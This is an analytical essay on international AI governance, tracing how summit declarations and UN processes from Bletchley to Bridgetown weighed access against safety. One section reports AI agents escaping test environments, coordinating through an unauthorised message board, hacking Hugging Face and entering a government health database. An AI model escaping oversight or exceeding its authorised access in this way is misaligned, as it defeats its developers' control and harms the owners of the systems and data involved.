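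No other summit text is as specific about severe risks. The ministers named the risk that a model could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and the risk that a model could escape human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit in France.

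The same ministers committed to AI education and to closing divides, and saw a need for more joint research and training with developing countries. Governments from Africa, Asia and Latin America therefore signed the series' most detailed language on loss of control together with its longest passage on inclusion up to then. Their signatures are some evidence that concern about catastrophic risk is not limited to rich governments, but a non-binding statement is easy to sign, and signing one does not prove that a ministry at home spent time on the subject.

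According to Abraham's page, 20 companies joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each promised to define which risks it would consider intolerable, test its models against that limit, and hold back any model whose risks it could not reduce below it.

### Paris, February 2025

France changed the summit's title from "safety" to "action" and invited India to co-chair. The AI Now Institute (2026), a New York research group critical of the technology industry, says the French summit centred on AI in the public interest. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists the summit's five themes as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance.

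The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) sets out six priorities, the first of which is to reduce digital divides by making AI more accessible. The signatories noted that this was the first summit to discuss AI and energy, and they backed new observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. Nine countries, including Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, appear as founding members of the public-interest platform that became Current AI.

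Frontier risk almost disappeared from the statement. In one paragraph, the signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. The only remaining use of "risk" concerns the integrity of information. The statement does not mention weapons, loss of control, or the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to settle by then.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned in his Paris speech against excessive regulation of AI. Britain's objection was partly that the statement was too weak on danger. A government spokesperson said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with the harder questions of national security. A few days later Britain, which had hosted the first summit, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute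 but kept its work on severe risks.

China and India both signed. ThePrint reported that 58 countries signed, along with the EU and the African Union. The list attached to the statement numbers 58 countries but includes Estonia twice, so it names 57. Non-governmental bodies also signed, including the AI company Hugging Face and the European consumer organisation BEUC.

### New Delhi, February 2026

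India organised its declaration around seven pillars, which it called chakras:

- democratising AI resources
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- science
- access for social empowerment
- human capital, meaning skills and training
- resilience, innovation and efficiency, mostly about energy use

Each pillar has at least one project, such as a collection of AI applications that other countries can copy, a network of scientific institutions, or a guide to training workers. In the text India's Ministry of External Affairs published, governments mostly "take note of" these projects, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages.

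According to Abraham, the working groups that India set up to prepare the declaration included one on "*Safe* and Trusted AI" and another on "*Inclusion* for Social Empowerment". The declaration renamed these pillars "*Secure* and Trusted AI" and "*Access* for Social Empowerment". Security usually means protecting systems against attack, which is narrower than safety, and access is likewise narrower than inclusion. No public document explains the changes, but they were settled before the summit began, since they were already in the draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February.

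Although it came from the first AI summit in the Global South, the declaration also does not use the phrases "Global South" or "developing countries", or mention a digital divide. Governments instead wrote of helping "all countries" to develop, adopt and deploy AI. Rich countries can sign such wording more easily because it gives no country a special claim to assistance.

News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian state broadcaster, reported on 21 February that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration. More governments then joined. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU by 26 February, and *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian government information portal Vikaspedia, lists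 91 endorsers. The foreign ministry lists 92: 90 countries, the EU, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poor regions. Many articles still give the figure as 88.

The United States and Britain returned as signatories, though the United States signed more because of trade and competition with China than because of the text's view of safety. Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine also signed, which suggests that the declaration requires little of its signatories. Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, are missing from the list. Both had signed in Paris, and Nigeria had co-chaired the working group on inclusion. No public explanation shows whether either absence was an objection or an oversight.

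| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul leaders 2024 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries signing | 28 | 10 | 27 | 57 | 90 |
| From Africa | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| From Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| United States and United Kingdom | Both | Both | Both | Neither | Both |
| China | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

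Participation from the Global South grew a great deal over the series of summits, but not steadily, as fewer Southern countries joined the Seoul leaders' text than the Bletchley declaration. The texts also became less demanding as more countries joined, which partly explains the growth.

### Counting the words

Counting a few terms in each declaration is a simple test of the claim that access displaced safety. The count below covers the running text and leaves out titles, section headings, notes and signatories. It includes all forms of a word, so "risk-based" counts as risk and "accessibility" as access, but it excludes "safeguards" and "including". It also includes terms in the names of other events and documents, such as "AI Safety Summit". For Seoul, it uses the leaders' declaration.

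| Word | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 15 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| risk | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| frontier | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| inclusive, inclusivity, inclusion | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| access, accessible, accessibility | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| digital divide(s) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| voluntary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Mentions of "access" grew, and counting New Delhi's section headings would raise the total there to eight. "Safe" and "risk" fell to zero in New Delhi, as the common account would predict, but so did "inclusive", which had not risen at any earlier summit. On this evidence, safety did not give way to inclusion.

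Abraham has published a similar table with far larger numbers for the early summits, including 82 uses of "safe" or "safety" and 57 of "risk" for Bletchley. He counted across "major outcome documents", while the Bletchley declaration alone contains 15 and 18. Adding the British Chair's Summary brings the totals to about 54 and 52, and other papers from the summit, such as the statement on safety testing, may account for the rest. His count of 26 uses of "risk" for Seoul exactly matches the combined total in the leaders' and ministers' texts. His figures for Paris, six and one, match the summit's single statement.

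His table therefore compares a set of documents from the early summits with one short statement from Paris, which makes the fall look steeper than it was. In the declarations alone, uses of "risk" still fell, but from 18 to 1 rather than from 57 to 1.

Word counts are a poor guide to what the summit declarations mean. Bletchley's only "access" word is "accessibility", which appears in a list of areas of daily life that already use AI, such as health and justice, and does not refer to poor countries obtaining the technology. Yet Bletchley has a passage on helping developing countries build AI capacity, while New Delhi mentions access seven times but never names developing countries. Two of the six "safe" words in the Paris text appear in lists of adjectives such as "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and another is part of the Bletchley summit's name.

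The Seoul declaration is much shorter than Bletchley's, so "safe" and "safety", which it uses 12 times, make up a larger share of its words. A word count also doesn't show whether a government promised something or only took note of it, and it leaves out any work that officials did outside the declaration.

### Safety work beside the New Delhi text

India's working group on safe and trusted AI met in Chennai on 10 and 11 December 2025, alongside a public conference on safety, risk reduction and governance. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the group, and Brazil and Japan were partner countries. Abraham's list of preparatory events also includes a London meeting that December, with the British institute, on putting AI safety into practice in the Global South. AI safety had a place in the preparations but not in the wording of the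 declaration.

The group's main product is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared online collection of technical resources, tests, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can use and adapt. For a regulator in a country with no testing institute, free tests could be more useful than another statement about risk. The collection's value depends on what institutes and companies contribute and whether anyone keeps it up to date, because the declaration provides no budget or staff for it. Governments described it, like everything else they agreed, as voluntary and non-binding.

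AI companies also pledged to improve how they evaluate models in more languages. Accuracy and safeguards can both be weaker outside English, so better tests would help people who want to use a model and people who worry about its misuse. The pledge has no enforcement mechanism, so the companies' published test results will be the only real evidence of whether they kept it.

The New Delhi declaration has one paragraph on safety. In it, governments described secure, trustworthy and robust AI as the foundation of trust and recognised "industry-led voluntary measures". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* treats that paragraph as a sign that safety "still played a part" in New Delhi. That is a fair description of the meeting but a generous one of the text, because the paragraph doesn't mention catastrophic harm, which the Bletchley declaration had named, or the severe risks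 that India's own minister had formally acknowledged in Seoul.

### What people thought New Delhi had achieved

The summit's scale impressed almost everyone. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports hundreds of thousands of participants. The leaders of Brazil, France, Spain, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka attended, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet. One participant described Chinese participation as "almost nonexistent" and attributed this to the overlap with the Chinese New Year, though China still endorsed the declaration.

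Commentators were less enthusiastic about the summit's substance. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Many had hoped that middle powers would find a way to keep the benefits of AI from being concentrated in a few American and Chinese companies, and some of them left with mixed feelings. Brookings thought the event was more of a trade show than a policy conference.

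Fortune also reported that the declaration came out late on Saturday, a day later than most people had expected. Since the wording had hardly changed in eleven days, the delay probably came from collecting endorsements. India achieved a diplomatic success by getting the United States and China to endorse the same text a year after the Paris refusal, but to do so it had to accept a text that required nothing of either country.

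These judgements depend on what each observer thought the summit was for. An Indian start-up that met investors, or a ministry that found a partner for a language project, benefited from the trade show. But people who wanted the Seoul ministers' thresholds for severe risk to become rules got nothing from this summit or the one in Paris.

### The plans for Geneva

In New Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, offered Geneva as the next venue. The summit will take place there on 21 and 22 June 2027, and Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates would host the following one in 2028. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity "for all", and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The word "safe", missing from New Delhi's text, has therefore returned,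 though "safe use" could cover risks ranging from a faulty hospital tool to a biological weapon.

Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to lead preparations for the Geneva summit. The Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. Switzerland will mainly invite ministers responsible for AI rather than heads of state. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that the summit will run back-to-back with AI for Good, the ITU's yearly conference on practical uses of AI.

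Swiss politicians disagree about how ambitious the summit should be. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, wants a joint declaration that governments would develop further in the Emirates a year later. In Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026), he argues for as little regulation as possible and for leaving most standards to companies. He welcomed large American AI companies' decision to slow down as a sign that they were covering some of the risk themselves.

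In a motion, members of parliament from all six parliamentary groups asked the Swiss government to put global AI risks at the centre of the 2027 Geneva summit and to provide more money, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. The French-language version, *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*, specifies that they want a focus on extreme risks and "verifiable results" instead of non-binding declarations of intent. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member and one of the motion's sponsors, writes in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the Federal Council now recommends accepting it. He would like countries to negotiate rules for the biggest AI dangers in Geneva, as they do for large banks in Basel. Andrey is campaigning for the motion, and the government could accept it but carry it out only modestly.

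Access is on the Swiss list too. At the UN Global Dialogue in July, Rösti listed the participation of all countries in AI, including developing ones, among the questions Switzerland would press in 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Parmelin promised continuity with New Delhi when he visited India in October. The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that he offered the International Computation and AI Network, a Swiss-backed scheme for sharing AI research and its benefits across regions, as one way to build on India's work. He also said that Switzerland was still refining the themes, so the members of parliament and the governments that signed in New Delhi have several months to influence the draft.

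## How equal votes at the United Nations brought in capacity-building

India drafted the New Delhi declaration and was free to leave out the words "developing countries". A government that wants the UN General Assembly to adopt a text on AI has less freedom, because developing countries hold most of the votes and expect something in return for their support. Few of them have companies that build frontier models, so international rules on those models would change little for their own ministries. They do need trained staff, computing power and a say in rules that others write.

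The UN's habit of adopting texts without a vote also helps capacity-building. A sponsor that wants consensus removes whatever an important government would oppose. Capacity-building passes easily because a resolution can urge rich countries to help without naming a sum. Limits on frontier models are much harder to agree on because the United States, home to most of the leading companies, does not want the UN to supervise them.

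### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, and member states adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 of them, including China, co-sponsored it. Its title, "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development", combined the American interest in safe systems with sustainable development, the main concern of most UN members.

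In the text, states urged one another to help developing countries gain fair access to AI and close the digital divide. They also agreed that nobody should use AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. They listed accidents and malicious actors among the problems that AI without adequate safeguards could make worse. They did not mention catastrophe or loss of control, although less than five months earlier the United States had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "catastrophic" harm. American policy had hardly changed in that time, but the Americans were now writing for 193 governments instead of 28.

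China followed with a resolution on AI capacity-building, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, again without a vote. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, and the United States supported it. States encouraged cooperation on training, research and technology transfer on agreed terms, between rich and poor countries and among poor ones. They also called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. That phrase suited China, which faced American export controls on advanced chips.

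Neither resolution gives developing countries money or computing power, or a right to claim them, and both cover only non-military AI. Their main effect was to make capacity-building a routine part of the UN's work on AI, so anyone who left it out of a later text would have had to explain why. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report written largely by researchers in Beijing, lists both resolutions as steps towards a global system centred on the UN. Its order of events is right, but the Chinese government wants a UN-centred system, and many of the other governments that voted for the resolutions had not chosen one.

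### The 118 countries outside the clubs

Guterres had set up an advisory body of 39 experts in October 2023, and its final report appeared in September 2024, a few days before the Summit of the Future. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* is the source of the best-known statistic on exclusion from AI governance. Seven of the UN's 193 member states took part in all seven of the major initiatives that the experts examined, and 118 took part in none. The seven initiatives were:

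- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly wealthy democracies (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministers' statement (2024)

The experts counted a country as taking part if it had endorsed the text or, for the convention, joined the drafting. They did not count a country merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. They left out agreements within a single region and everything the UN had done.

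The figure of seven is less informative than it looks, because only G7 countries could sign the G7 statement and so no more than seven states could ever have been in all seven initiatives. The figure of 118 is more useful. It shows that most of the world was outside the groups in which wealthy countries did much of their work on AI, though those states may still have had a part in other international texts on AI. UNESCO's member states, for example, all adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

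The experts' 2024 count is also out of date. Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so a new count that included it would find at most about 103 states outside every initiative. The real number would be lower, since some countries that did not sign in New Delhi, such as Nigeria and South Africa, had joined earlier texts. The New Delhi signatories took on no obligations, but the experts also counted endorsements of that kind in 2024.

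### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

The advisory body recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a training network, a global fund and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. Member states took up the first two in the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital technology that they annexed to the Pact for the Future in September 2024. They were more cautious about money, and asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways of financing capacity-building. He did so, but the fund he has promoted since then still needs donors.

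In the compact, developing countries gained a written commitment to their full and equal representation in governing AI and two places to exercise it, but no budget. States did not agree on any test or limit for frontier models, so governments worried about catastrophic risk also received only a promise of discussion.

Negotiators needed almost another year to settle how the two bodies would work. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Members of the UN Scientific Panel serve in a personal capacity and report on the evidence every year. The UN Global Dialogue meets yearly for up to two days in Geneva or New York, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

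The resolution gives the Dialogue seven themes, two of which directly concern access. One is capacity gaps, including the need to "build capacity in high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries". The other is open-source software, open data and open models. The remaining themes are safe, secure and trustworthy AI; the social, economic and cultural effects of AI; compatibility between national approaches; human rights; and transparency, accountability and human oversight. Delegates can raise loss of control under the first or last of these remaining themes, but they are not required to discuss it.

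The resolution gives the Dialogue no power to make rules or spend money, and the panel has no authority over companies. A small state gains a seat that does not depend on an invitation, and scientific advice that it could not afford to produce itself.

Equal votes then protected the panel from American opposition. When the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States objected that the UN was exceeding its role. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, and only Paraguay voted with the United States. A summit host that badly wanted the United States to sign might have dropped the plan.

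### What governments asked for

Consultations for the first Dialogue ran for six months from January 2026, by theme, by region and online. Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reported the UN's account of the results at the opening. Governments were the only group to place capacity-building first, while most other groups, including companies, academics and civil society, placed safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, along with the social and economic effects of AI.

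This ranking is the clearest evidence that governments put access ahead of safety, but it depends heavily on how the UN asked the question. The UN asked each respondent to choose up to four of the seven themes in resolution 79/325 as "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity" (wording reproduced in the OECD's submission, 2026). Respondents did not put their choices in order, so the ranking most likely reflects how many members of each group chose each theme.

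A government could therefore tick both capacity-building and safety, and many probably did. The question was also about what respondents intended to work on, so a health ministry might consider uncontrollable AI the worst danger and still choose capacity-building. It can train nurses, but it can't inspect an AI laboratory in California.

The safety box is just as ambiguous. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" covers safety in the broad sense, so a campaigner against biased welfare software and a researcher who fears human extinction would have ticked the same box. That non-governmental groups preferred safety therefore does not show that they put existential risk first. Respondents also chose to take part rather than being sampled. The UN has put the submissions online with its own analysis, so others can check how large the differences were.

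### Geneva, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states could attend, and the UN counted delegations from 163 countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings briefing, nevertheless describes it as the first international AI forum at which all 193 sat at the same table. Estimates of total attendance range from just over 3,000, in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, to more than 4,200, in *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. More than 60 ministers attended.

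Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. That figure must be too high, though the meeting did bring in many newcomers. Ninety countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration five months earlier, and only 30 UN members missed Geneva, so at least 60 of the countries in Geneva had already endorsed a summit text. He may have been relying on the advisory body's older count.

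The organisers gave access and safety equal places on the programme, with one plenary session each on the opportunities of AI, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. In his opening speech, Guterres warned against letting the world "vibe-code" its future, a term for accepting whatever software an AI writes from loose instructions. He called for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, a pledge on children's safety, controls on autonomous weapons, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030.

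The United States, the largest AI power, sent officials rather than political leaders. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about adoption and economic growth. Roberto Viola of the European Commission asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom on standards.

The Scientific Panel supplied a first version of that baseline. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The UN chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates. Their preliminary report, published on 1 July, covers both access and safety, which diplomats often discuss in separate sessions. The panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for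 everyone else. It also reports that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling such agents lag behind.

The panel went further on the AI divide than most summit texts. Its members argue that the divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, and that this capacity includes talent and competent public services as well as access to the technology. They also warn that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. But the co-chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought that doing so would politicise the evidence.

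The Dialogue's own co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity and do not merely gain access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI, so closing them needs sustained investment.
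- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Loss of control and catastrophic misuse are not among the four areas, although delegates discussed severe risks. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that participants in Geneva acknowledged a growing gap between what AI can do and what risk management can handle. Governments recognised this gap but were not ready to agree on who should close it. The consultation seems to have been a good guide to the result, since the theme that governments had put first appears in two of the four areas.

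The EJIL: Talk! post, by three legal scholars, compares countries' statements and comes to a similar view. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, whereas the Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The post found one recurring theme that might lead to actual commitments, which was universal access to AI together with the ability to set conditions on it. It found little in the statements about a forum that could keep AI from endangering peace and security.

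Experts who discussed Geneva at a closed Brookings meeting later in July were cautiously positive. Several thought the panel's report had given the UN something to say on safety as well as capacity-building, and more than one called the Dialogue the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the debate abstract. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) assesses a proposal from Geneva for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives and develop shared minimum safety standards. The paper concludes that the proposal could not offset American and Chinese dominance but could strengthen other countries' collective position. PRI, a UN-supported network of investors, reports that Southern governments in Geneva wanted technical assistance and a real part in developing AI, not only access to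 tools.

### How AI agents changed the debate

Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, the month of the Geneva meeting, a large group of agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. The UN Scientific Panel described the attack in a brief on AI agents and misalignment, which is when systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that the brief appeared just as the General Assembly opened in September. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

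These incidents made catastrophic risk more credible to diplomats who had doubted forecasts about future machines. Agents had evaded their controls, and an independent UN body had written up one of the cases. The database belonged to a government with no frontier AI company of its own, so loss of control no longer looked like a problem only for the countries that build the models.

However, the incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, and people regained control. The three conditions for loss of control are ability, tendency and deployment where the damage would be great, and the incidents bear mostly on the first two. They are strong evidence that agents can escape a test and act together in ways their developers did not want, but much weaker evidence about human extinction.

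Days before the session opened, Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats". He was using "existential" loosely, but he put the fear of uncontrolled AI alongside the complaint of poorer countries. dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) reports that concern had grown the week before, when a former researcher at Anthropic warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

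France held the presidency of the Security Council that month and used it to call a ministerial meeting on frontier AI on 23 September. The Council had discussed AI since 2023, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to work together.

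Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China has backed a central role for the UN, so the two countries with the most advanced AI disagreed about whether the UN should govern it. They still reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents that week, but the other 191 member states had no part in negotiating it.

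Votes in the Security Council are unequal because five of its 15 members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. The most prominent UN debate on catastrophic risk took place there, where most developing countries have no seat. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was an elected member, and its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, used the session to talk about exclusion, saying that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), a Reuters report, includes her remarks and a warning from John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, that badly governed AI could leave poorer countries dependent on foreign technology and foreign rules.

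The foreign minister of Bangladesh, who presided over the General Assembly's annual debate, said in his closing speech that 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. UN officials have also cited a count of 135 leaders who raised AI during the week, up from three in 2017. This second count, which appears in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), probably covers more events than the main debate.

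The striking increase began long before the incidents. The earlier count covered speeches that governments gave in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. A single sentence could count as a mention, and the total does not separate speakers who feared losing control of AI from those who feared being left without it. The foreign minister said that many speakers had treated AI as a question of who designs it, who benefits, who bears the risk and who is responsible for harm. The UN's summary listed control, accountability and equitable access as the main issues.

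Donald Trump told the Assembly that warnings about AI, like warnings about climate change, were overblown. But more than 20 countries and the EU called that month for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. By late November 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. A separate call from a summit hosted by Emmanuel Macron had the support of 17 states and 10 AI developers.

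As with summit declarations, the sponsors of these calls wrote the text and others could join. Sponsors who don't need a majority can ask for more. If Norway and Finland had taken their call to the General Assembly, they would have faced American opposition and probably requests to add finance and technology transfer.

### Bridgetown and the position at the end of 2026

On 23 November Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, co-hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The AI summits that followed Bletchley Park had dropped "safety" from their titles, but this one, held in a small developing country, had the word in its title again. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026) reports Guterres's warning that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". He asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral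 framework for managing AI risks, with independent evaluation of powerful models and reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. It would give countries a structure for building their own safety institutions, and Guterres did not want a single model for all of them. To show the need, Gill cited figures from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, and low-income countries have six. If an agent attacked a ministry in a low-income country, the ministry might have no team to call.

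The Bridgetown meeting addressed access in a second roundtable, on inclusion and linguistic diversity. In the closing Call to Action, the hosts urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed shared regional pools of GPUs to give every country basic computing power. Participants also urged support for keeping frontier models under human control. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted countries to be able to test AI in their local conditions, and that he pointed to a UN-supported network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions.

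Mottley said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government needed a way to switch off a system it had bought. She wanted the switch to be a condition of purchase. For a country that imports all its AI, the terms of access are one of the few ways to influence safety.

None of this is binding. Delegations did not negotiate the Call to Action, no donor has promised money under it, and neither the United States nor China had publicly committed to the framework. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's transport and communications ministry said the main message was human-centred, well-governed AI with benefits shared more evenly. The minister said the summit had heeded the call for control of frontier models.

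Access kept its place in speeches during these months. Leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America raised it throughout September, and organisers gave it a session even at a summit on safety. But it probably lost ground in headlines and in senior officials' time, because the Security Council met about dangerous systems and held no comparable meeting on shared computing. Guterres also set a one-year deadline for the risk framework, while the proposed fund for capacity-building has none. Access was already short of money before the agents escaped, so the shortage is hard to blame on renewed fear of catastrophe.

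Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will inherit both proposals. The UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea will co-chair the next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They are expected to work towards common understandings on priorities, which is more than was attempted at the Geneva Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the inclusiveness that makes the forum legitimate also makes it harder to agree on more than the minimum all participants will accept.

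Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration* proposes that reviewers of the next session ask whether affected communities and Global Majority researchers were consulted and whether their knowledge changed the conclusions. It also argues that the Dialogue must make room for serious discussion of catastrophic and existential risk, and that private interests must not be able to dominate that discussion. There may be little time to do either, because the General Assembly has so far given the Dialogue a mandate for only one more session, as participants in the Brookings meeting noted, although the UN describes it as a yearly event. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue, and member states will have to decide whether it does.

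## Why the United States, China, India and AI companies back wider access

Developing countries have enough votes to keep access on the UN's agenda, but they own few of the chips, models and data centres they are asking for. The governments and companies that do own them also back wider access. Each has products to sell or influence to gain, and this affects which kinds of access they offer.

### The United States and its exports

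The United States refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025 but endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. It never officially explained the refusal. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by IDSA, a New Delhi defence and security think tank, infers from JD Vance's speech in Paris that the administration feared regulation would stifle innovation. Both texts called for wider access to AI, so that goal alone cannot explain why the United States endorsed only the second.

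India's repeated use of the word "voluntary" helped win US support for wider access, which also suited American policy. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which aims to spread American AI systems, hardware and technical standards around the world. The plan promotes exports of a "full stack" of chips, cloud services and models that a country can buy together. Buyers will probably stay with their supplier, because their engineers learn its tools and their software depends on them.

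In New Delhi, the White House's Michael Kratsios presented this package of American technology as a route to "strategic autonomy", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Under the American AI Exports Program, partner governments would build "sovereign" systems on American chips, clouds and models while keeping sensitive data inside their borders. The Commerce Department would include leading local AI firms in the packages, and a new Tech Corps within the Peace Corps would help install them. Several agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, would help finance them. In the same speech, Kratsios repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

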